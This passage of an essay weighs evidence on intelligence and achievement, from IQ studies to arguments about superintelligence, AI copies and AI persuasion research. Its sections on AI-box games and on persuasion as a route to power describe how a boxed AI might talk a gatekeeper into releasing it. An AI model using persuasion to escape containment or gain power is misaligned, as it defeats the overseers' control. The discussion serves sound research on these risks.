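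Under the revision, ability accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in job performance, down from about 26 percent, since this share is the square of the correlation. A mental test would be useful at either figure to an employer with many jobs to fill. But a supervisor's rating of a bank clerk compares the clerk with other clerks, and has little to do with the eminence that Terman hoped to find.

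### What a correlation implies for an IQ of 160

The difference between a correlation of 0.3 and one of 0.5 matters a lot at the top of the scale. Suppose IQ and achievement both follow a bell curve and are linearly related with correlation *r*. On average, a person *z* standard deviations above the mean in IQ will be *r* × *z* standard deviations above the mean in achievement. Individuals will vary around this average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

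An IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between IQ and achievement is 0.3, people with this IQ will average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in achievement, and about 12 percent of them will reach the top 1 percent, which starts at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.5, they will average 2 standard deviations above the mean, and about 35 percent will reach the top 1 percent.

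| IQ | Chance of the top 1% if the correlation is 0.3 | Chance if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 115 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 130 | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| 145 | 6.7% | 17% |
| 160 | 12% | 35% |

A person with an IQ of 160 is therefore about 16 times as likely as a person of average IQ to reach the top 1 percent if the correlation is 0.3, and nearly 100 times as likely if it is 0.5. In both cases, though, most people with an IQ of 160 do not reach the top 1 percent.

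Most people in the top 1 percent for achievement have IQs well below 160, because so many more people have IQs in that range. In a population of one million, 10,000 people are in the top 1 percent for achievement, but only about 32 have an IQ of 160 or more. If the correlation between IQ and achievement is 0.3, the 10,000 top achievers would have an average IQ of about 112, and about 4 of them would have an IQ of 160 or more. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would be about 120, and about 13 would have an IQ that high.

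SMPY's results roughly fit this model. For a group in the top 1 in 10,000, a doctorate rate of 44 percent, compared with 2 percent in the population, implies a correlation of a little under 0.5, and a patent rate of 15 percent, compared with 1 percent, implies about 0.34. These estimates are crude because the participants had unusual educational help, nearly four fifths of them were male, and the calculation assumes that a high SAT score is equivalent to a high IQ.

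The model assumes that the line stays straight even at the highest IQs. If extra IQ stopped helping at some point, the lower rows of the table would overstate its benefit.

### Is there a threshold?

According to the threshold hypothesis, extra IQ stops adding to achievement above a certain level, which its supporters often put at 120. In a 2005 letter to the journal *Science*, 79 scientists and university administrators wrote that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers.

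Psychologists originally applied the threshold hypothesis to creativity. Wai and Brown found little consistent support for it in their review. Several of the studies that reported a threshold used small samples, and the threshold varied between studies. Joy Paul Guilford, the psychologist who popularised the idea, could not confirm it either. But intelligence and creative achievement are only weakly related at any level, with a correlation of about 0.16, or 0.21 after correcting for measurement error. Highly creative people with unremarkable IQs are easy to find because the relationship is so weak.

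A milder version is that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creative achievement. Wai and Brown mention research in which people with below-average reasoning scores in childhood rarely had major creative achievements later, but many people with high scores also had none. High ability may also matter partly because people need it to get into places such as good graduate schools.

*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) uses SMPY's results to argue that the returns to a higher IQ don't stop at 120. If they did, higher and lower scorers within the top 1 percent in mathematics should have done equally well, but they differed in education, work and creative output decades later.

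In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a threshold in the general population above which higher ability stops helping. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, covering outcomes in education, work, health and social life. Higher ability in youth was associated with better results on most of these outcomes. The researchers then checked whether a curve fit the data better than a straight line, as it should if the benefits level off. On average, the curve explained only another 0.1 percent of the variation. They found no threshold, and almost no sign that higher scores did any harm.

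This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120. It provides little evidence about IQs of 150 or 160, because a random sample of that size would include only about 65 people above 145. SMPY's samples are much better for studying that range, though less representative.

The best evidence for a plateau comes from a 2023 study of about 59,000 Swedish men. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the men's pay with their scores on the compulsory military test of cognitive ability they had taken at about 18. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker.

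The Swedish result conflicts less with the findings of Brown, Wai and Chabris than it seems to, because the two teams asked different questions. Brown, Wai and Chabris asked whether people with higher IQs do better on average, while Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol asked whether people who earn more have higher IQs on average.

A higher IQ can improve a person's chance of becoming rich even if the richest people are no brighter than those who earn less. Suppose that bright people are more likely to become engineers, and that a few engineers become rich because someone happens to buy the firm they work for. Those engineers are on average no brighter than their colleagues, so average ability stops rising with pay. But a higher IQ still improved each person's chance of becoming an engineer, and so of getting rich this way.

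Even without a plateau, we should also expect average IQ to rise only slowly with achievement. In the model with a correlation of 0.3, the top 10 percent of achievers have an average IQ of 108, the top 1 percent 112 and the top 0.1 percent 115. The military test makes such a small rise harder to detect, because researchers usually receive its results in nine bands, and the highest band contains roughly the top 4 percent of men.

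Still, the model predicts a slight rise where the Swedish researchers found a slight fall, so it seems to overstate the role of ability at the very top of the Swedish pay scale. Other Nordic countries may be different. A 2024 study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no such plateau in Norway or Finland.

In 2018, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used the Swedish military tests to study chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and was about as able as the typical doctor. When the researchers combined cognitive ability with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, the median executive was in the top 5 percent, but hardly any of the men who scored that high ran a large company.

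### Inventors, mathematicians and wealth

One might expect invention to depend more on intelligence than management does. In a 2017 study, Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen matched Finnish men's military test scores with data on patents and family income. Men with higher IQs were more likely to become inventors, partly because they got more education. IQ had a larger effect on whether men became inventors than on whether they became doctors or lawyers.

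The effect of IQ also held when Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age, who share most of their family background. The effect is therefore less likely to come from having rich or educated parents. But it was larger for sons of fathers with higher incomes, which suggests that Finland was losing some potential inventors from poorer families.

In a 2020 paper, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied a much more select group, the teenagers who compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competitors can score up to 42 points, and each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. At that rate, a competitor who scored ten points more than another would have about 29 percent more publications.

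Olympiad scores reflect training as well as talent, and the Olympiad is not an IQ test. But every competitor is among the best young mathematicians in their country, so if there is a threshold beyond which more ability stops helping in mathematical research, it must be extremely high. Opportunity also mattered, since competitors from low-income countries later published 34 percent less than those from high-income countries with the same scores.

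Intelligence seems to have less to do with wealth than with income. In 2007 Jay Zagorsky examined about 7,400 Americans born between 1957 and 1964. After adjusting for other differences between them, he found that each additional IQ point went with about $200 to $600 more income a year, but he found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. Some people in the study with high scores had missed payments or reached the limit on their credit cards. People with higher IQs tend to get slightly better returns on their investments, but wealth also depends on inheritance, marriage, and how much people spend.

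Zagorsky's participants were only in their forties, so he may have missed differences that appear by retirement. Still, knowing two people's IQs would not help much in predicting which of them was richer.

### Unsuccessful geniuses

Christopher Langan is probably the best-known example of a person with a very high IQ and a modest career. Journalists have reported his IQ as between 195 and 210. He grew up in poverty and left university without a degree. According to his account in Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008), he lost a scholarship because his mother did not fill in a financial form. He later worked for many years as a bouncer at a bar on Long Island while developing a theory of the universe that has received little attention from academics.

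Gladwell uses this story to argue that intelligence is not enough without the social skills and support that middle-class families provide. He may well be right, but the figures for Terman's women and for Olympiad competitors from poor countries are better evidence than Langan's life. Nobody knows what Langan would have done with an IQ of 100, so his life can't show how much his intelligence helped him. His reported score is also doubtful, because no test has compared enough people to establish an IQ of 195.

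Even if the score were right, a moderate correlation between IQ and achievement would produce cases like his. About 11,000 Americans should have an IQ of 160 or more. With a correlation of 0.3, about 1,000 of them would be below average in achievement, and with 0.5 about 80 would. Journalists can easily find one of them, and they have more reason to write about a brilliant bouncer than about a brilliant accountant. Terence Tao's career is also a single case, so it doesn't show that people with very high IQs generally achieve more.

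William James Sidis entered Harvard in 1909 at the age of 11 and lectured to its mathematicians on four-dimensional geometry the following winter. When he graduated, he told reporters that he wanted to live in seclusion. As an adult he took a series of clerical jobs, wrote a long book about streetcar transfers, and sued *The New Yorker* for invading his privacy when it published an article about him. He would count as a failure by the measures in these studies, but patents, salaries and professorships are a poor measure of how well he achieved the seclusion he wanted.

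## How far can evidence about people be carried over to machines?

People with very high IQs tend to achieve more than others, but they do not run the world. Sceptics infer that a much cleverer machine would not run it either. Venkatesh Rao argues in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* that the sad or unimpressive lives of many people with record IQs show that intelligence has diminishing returns even in our own environment. His argument relies on cases like Christopher Langan's, which are a poor guide to what a high IQ usually brings. François Chollet made a better argument in 2017.

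### Chollet's argument

In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that what a person can do depends on the body, upbringing, tools, other people and inherited culture as well as the brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and faced few intellectual challenges. Chollet thought that even today people are held back more by their environment than by their brains.

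He used the lives of very clever people as a test. If the brain were the deciding factor, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but they do neither. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person today.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly argues that a modern person's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence. It imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. If Bob were twice as clever as anyone else, he would have a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but his technology would not be twice as good. The Manhattan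 Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about a hundred thousand people several years even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

### The narrow range of human brains

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that human brains are too alike to show what a very different mind could do. Albert Einstein's brain, for example, was neither a hundred times larger nor ten thousand times faster than other people's.

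Einstein probably did not have a complex mental ability that other people lack altogether. Suppose such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the genes because of the ability. Complex abilities therefore tend to spread through the whole species or not develop at all.

Range restriction made Terman's comparison of his most and least successful men uninformative, and it is a larger problem when we generalize from people to machines. If all human minds lie in a small part of the range of possible minds, we can't learn from even a perfect study of IQ what happens outside that part. People who expect great things from superintelligence also can't assume that the upward trend in SMPY's results extends to machines, because the returns to intelligence could rise or level off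 anywhere beyond the human range.

People may differ more in what they can do than in their brains. AI Impacts gives the example of chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale. With a gap that large, the weaker player would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Computers took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur level to beating the world champion. But chess players also differ in how much they have practised and studied, so a gap of 2,000 points does not imply an equally large difference in intelligence.

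Exceptional people can also serve as evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* lists feats that many of us would have thought impossible:

- Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for guessing where photographs were taken, correctly placed a picture of plain blue sky in Indonesia.
- The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after a twenty-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows.
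- Magnus Carlsen played chess blindfolded against ten people.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.

If human brains can do these things, a superintelligence could presumably do other things that obey the laws of physics but would look like magic to us.

Readers of the essay raised good objections. Rainbolt's video shows his best guesses, and he credits his skill largely to practice. Guzmán had money for bribes and a brother who ran the business, and bank robbers surrounded by police have good reasons to surrender. Cameras and chess programs already match Wiltshire and Carlsen, and owning them gives people little power. The examples show that our sense of what is impossible is unreliable, but they are much weaker evidence that general intelligence brings power, since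 each person has one extraordinary skill. A machine with all these skills would be more formidable, but the examples give no reason to think that greater intelligence would produce all of them.

### Chimpanzees and cumulative culture

Yudkowsky also asked why Chollet's argument doesn't apply to chimpanzees. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't mean that no human could walk on the Moon. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material, by his figure, and a human brain is only about three times as large. Yet people decide whether chimpanzees survive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* to argue that limits on intelligence need not be near the human level.

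The comparison shows that a modest biological difference can accompany an enormous difference in power. It doesn't show how the biological difference produced the difference in power, and a more intelligent species doesn't always have power over a less intelligent one. AI Impacts points out that elephants have no obvious control over gnats.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success instead to cumulative culture. People copy useful skills from one another, improve them slightly and pass them on, so that after many generations a group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone. *Small steps for mankind* summarises Henrich's view that this process, more than individual intelligence, made our species exceptional. One of his examples is the Australian expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 after living on nardoo, a fern that local people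 knew how to prepare safely. Although the explorers were as intelligent as anyone else, they didn't know how to prepare it.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* applies the idea to invention. Most large innovations come from luck and from combining existing ideas, and they don't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. Innovation speeds up when people have more contact with each other, copy more accurately and have a greater variety of ideas.

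Experiments support a mixture of the two explanations. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple learning programs make virtual artefacts. Human reasoning mattered a good deal, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Chimpanzees also have some culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group that combined several animals' attempts into a new technique, which others then learned by watching. So culture alone doesn't separate humans from chimpanzees, and something in human biology must allow our culture to accumulate so much further.

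History suggests that, once human brains had evolved, most of the growth in human power came from accumulated knowledge. People with brains much like ours lived as hunter-gatherers for most of the past 300,000 years. Yudkowsky's example of apparent magic fits this account better than his own. He says that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. But people in 1517 had the same brains as we do and lacked only the discoveries of the five centuries since.

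Richard Ngo offers a third explanation in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He thinks chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but that evolution did not direct it towards learning economically valuable skills. Humans have a range of small adaptations that direct their intelligence towards such skills. If he is right, AI systems may not make a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human, because developers already train them on valuable skills.

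If culture explains most of human power, a machine slightly cleverer than a person would not have the advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees. On its own, it would be more like Alice. But no developer builds a machine cut off from human culture. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is why Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, see AI as the next stage of cumulative culture, after language, writing and bureaucracy. They expect any future intelligence explosion to come from societies of people and machines rather than a single giant mind.

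A machine can also sometimes do without the knowledge people have accumulated. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and surpassed all human masters in three days. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games and see immediately who won, whereas nobody can practise running a country this way.

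AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so the cultural explanation may favour machines in the end. But some knowledge exists only in habits or the design of a factory. People also get power from their jobs, legal rights and relationships, which society may not grant to machines.

### What no high-IQ person has

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. The table compares them with the human case.

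| Advantage | A machine | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Takes in several books in seconds | Takes hours to read one |
| Processing speed | Thinks faster, or along more lines at once, on better hardware | Has a brain whose speed hardly changes |
| Memory | Can memorise large parts of the internet and keep far more in working memory | Keeps a few items in mind at a time |
| Independence from hardware | Can move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Cannot leave the brain |
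| Exact copying | Passes everything it has learned to each copy, and can stop and restart | Has children who must learn from the beginning |
| Sharing of experience | Can exchange full records, or the changes that learning made | Has to put experience into words |

IQ studies cannot measure the effects of these advantages, because no participant had any of them. A person with an IQ of 160 reads somewhat faster than average, but cannot make 10,000 copies of themselves. This is a better reason to doubt Chollet's inference than the narrow range of human brains, because it doesn't depend on what minds beyond that range would be like.

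Genewein and colleagues also think the culture of advanced AI systems could eventually evolve much faster than ours, because people pass on what they know through speech and writing, which are slow and lose a lot of detail. But they mention possible disadvantages of machines. Brains may in principle use less energy than computers, and Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without that constraint might not form them.

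### Ten thousand copies

Suppose a company has a machine as able as one skilled professional, and runs 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can work all 8,760. Each copy therefore does about 44 years of human work in a year, roughly a whole career, and together they do about 438,000. In five and a half months they would put in as many working years as 20,000 experts do in a decade, which is the amount of labour in Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence. Copying also saves training time. If a specialism takes ten years to learn, 10,000 people need 100,000 years of study between them, but the machine has to learn it only once.

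A real case comes close to these numbers. Roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give speeds that grow without limit. Another model then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. If every agent ran the whole time, each wrote about 30 words a second, about 12 times as fast as people speak. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică* estimates that the computing would cost around $10 million at current prices. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that two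 researchers had solved a related problem, so other people's work played a part even here.

Most projects benefit less, because some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of the work must happen in order and *N* workers can divide the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For 10,000 copies it gives the following results, compared with one copy working at human speed.

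| Share of work that must happen in order | Gain from copying | Gain from copying and tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1% | 909 times | 9,090 times |
| 1% | 99 times | 990 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times |

If a tenth of the work must be done one step at a time, 10,000 copies would finish only slightly sooner than 100. Higher speed shortens every step that consists of thinking, but not the wait for a crop to grow or a court to rule. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. By the same formula, this implies that about 2 percent of the original time went on things that faster thinking can't shorten. If the share were 20 percent, progress would be only about five times as fast.

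Large teams also lose time to coordination. Ten thousand workers form almost 50 million pairs, and if every pair had to talk, the workers would have little time for anything else. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight programming projects to teams of 1 to 32 AI agents. The number of tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, so beyond that size the total number of tokens grew faster than the team. They did not measure the quality of the work in this comparison, so it doesn't show that teams of eight do the best work.

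In a hierarchy, most workers don't need to talk to each other directly. If every manager supervises ten others, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers, and the whole organization has only 11,110 reporting links. But a hierarchy does not help with every kind of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. The equal budgets matter because 10,000 copies running at full speed would have far more computing power than one, and could at worst leave a job to a single copy.

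Identical copies of an AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. An error that someone in a group of 10,000 people with different training might notice may be overlooked by all 10,000 copies. Derex and Boyd's groups did best when large and only partly connected, so copies that shared everything might lose some of the variety that helps people invent.

### More intelligence or more labour?

The copies in this example are no cleverer than the professional they match. Some critics therefore think "superintelligence" is the wrong word for what AI researchers describe, because faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing are better equipment for the same kind of thinking. They still consider such machines dangerous, since an ordinary error can do immense damage when a machine repeats it at high speed and on a large scale.

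They also argue that no higher kind of thinking is possible, because a machine that could not explain its answer to a patient human would not be showing intelligence. This makes the claim true by definition. But a computer could check that a proof was correct even if explaining it to a human would take longer than a lifetime.

Better equipment may also change what a mind can think about. Chollet has more recently argued that human intelligence is already close to the best possible at learning from experience, and that people can get most of a machine's other advantages from external tools. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone consider them all together. He thinks AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, after decades of human effort with computers had failed, because it could consider many variables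 together. But people designed AlphaFold and trained it on protein structures that other people had measured, so it is also an example of the kind of tool Chollet meant.

Bostrom's categories of speed and collective superintelligence cover a machine whose only advantage is its equipment, provided that advantage is large enough. The distinction between intelligence and labour still matters for power, because extra workers do not help with some tasks. AI Impacts imagines that mathematicians can solve problems up to level 9 in difficulty but none at level 10. Adding more mathematicians of the same ability may not help, in which case the first machine to solve a level 10 problem would surpass the whole of society while being only slightly better than the best person. Similarly, in 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online.

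Labour is also easier for others to buy. Genewein and colleagues expect "cognitive industrialization", in which the mental work today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a $10 million run like OpenAI's would cost about $2,400 after six years and about $10 after ten. People could then do far more, but when everyone can afford the same 10,000 copies, the copies give nobody an advantage over rivals. The copies themselves may not gain much power either, since their owners would normally choose their tasks and keep the money they earned.

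## Could a superintelligence persuade anyone of anything?

A machine that could talk anyone into anything would not need money or legal rights of its own, because it could persuade people who have them to use them on its behalf. That is why Bostrom counts social manipulation as a superpower. In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the more modest prediction that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which he thought might have some very strange results.

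Persuading better than any human is much easier than persuading anyone of anything, since even the best human persuaders often fail. Altman's prediction has largely come true for text conversations. In experiments that ended in 2026, AI systems changed opinions more than champion debaters did. But the AI systems shifted opinions by an average of only about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that shift disappeared within months.

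### The AI-box games

Some people have proposed keeping an advanced AI in a sealed computer, or "box", and letting it communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky replied that a mind far better than ours would persuade the gatekeeper to release it. People told him that nothing an AI typed could make them do that, so he offered to play the AI.

The players talked by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper won $10 or $20 by refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky, who played the AI, later wrote down the rules he says he had followed. He could not offer real rewards or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell and David McFadzean in 2002, and both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more games, played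 after people had offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and then stopped. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper also gave in.

Yudkowsky's rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome. He feared that people who read a transcript would decide that they would have resisted. He has said only that he used no special trick. His worry about readers is reasonable, but the secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether he won with arguments that would also work for a real machine. His gatekeepers may have cared little about $10, or liked the idea of a striking demonstration. Both his losses came when more money was at stake, but those opponents were also curious rather than sure that they could resist. Five games are too few to settle anything, and Yudkowsky calls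 the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Still, the games are a warning to anyone who assumes that no argument could persuade them because they can't think of one. They aren't a realistic model of containment, because a superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, but a real gatekeeper could walk away or consult a colleague, and would have far more to lose than $20.

### Hawking's cat

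The programmer Maciej Cegłowski mocked such claims in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, on his site Idle Words. He imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could learn everything about feline behaviour and still be unable to persuade an unwilling cat to go in. Albert Einstein, who was physically stronger, would have had to use force, and the cat might have resisted quite effectively. Cegłowski added that a mind far above ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

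The comparison fails because cats don't understand language. Hawking couldn't tell the cat that the vet would cure its earache, or promise it tuna, or lie about where they were going. People act on sentences about things they have never seen, so words can influence them in ways that wouldn't work on a cat. A language model has also learned from an enormous record of people arguing and changing their minds, whereas Hawking had no comparable record from cats. Besides, patient owners do get cats into carriers, often by leaving the carrier open for weeks with food inside, and they succeed because they have time and control the food.

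But language also gives people defences that cats lack. People can warn one another, check a claim elsewhere and ask what the speaker stands to gain. Cegłowski describes how the blogger Scott Alexander, as a young man, found crank histories completely convincing until he read the rebuttals, which convinced him too. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgement of such arguments. Someone who has learned this can refuse to act on an argument even when they can't find a flaw in it, so a cleverer argument would not help much to persuade them.

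### The human baseline

Political campaigns offer a baseline for human persuasion, because they spend heavily on it and researchers can measure the results. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns' visits, calls, letters and advertisements. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed voters' minds by contacting them months before election day, but the effect faded by then.

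The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and tend to keep their opinion when in doubt. In his view, propaganda works mainly on people who already partly agree with it. Nazi radio, for example, increased hostility to Jews where anti-Semitism had long been strong, but seems to have backfired where it had been weak.

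Most of Mercier's evidence concerns people who address a crowd, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Their belief fell by roughly 17 points on a 100-point scale, and it had not recovered two months later. This fits Mercier's view that people respond to good reasons. But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that chatbots could also talk people into conspiracy theories.

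### AI against champion debaters

The most demanding test so far compared AI systems with people of proven skill at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

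| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

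The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 fewer than the AI.

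Earlier researchers had compared AI mainly with ordinary people. In a 2025 experiment with 1,242 Americans, for example, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked persuaders to steer others towards particular answers in a quiz. People gave the answer they were steered towards about 68 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 60 percent when it was a human who earned a bonus for success.

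The AI beat the debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This is what Vinge called weak superhumanity, because the AI argued faster than the best humans but not better. The gap might also be smaller in practice, because the rules kept debaters from pasting in prepared answers, which a campaign's staff could do.

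Writing faster can't increase the effect indefinitely, because people have to read the replies. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, these take about eight minutes to read, which is already more than half of the 14 minutes. A superintelligence that wrote ten times as much would gain little, so it would have to choose its words better to be more persuasive.

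The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Newer models have also persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. A year earlier, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had found chatbots only about as persuasive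 as advertisements. Better models may explain the improvement, but the newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation instead of 281.

### From opinions to actions

A machine seeking power would need people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough to make them do so. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

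The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI got signatures mostly by prompting supporters to do something quick that they had not yet done.

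The debater study included a similar test with money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. Nobody in these experiments had to sacrifice much, so the results are weak evidence about whether a machine could persuade a guard to commit a crime.

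### Size, training and information

If persuasiveness rose steeply with general ability, we could expect a superintelligence to be far more persuasive than current models. The largest study of this question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, later published in *Science*). They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how much their opinions changed on a 100-point scale.

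Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points. If that trend continued, gaining another 16 points would take ten billion times as much computing. The trend was clear among models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, but not among those that companies had fine-tuned with their own methods.

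Training after the model has learned from its main body of text made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.6 for the leading companies' models. It raised one open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

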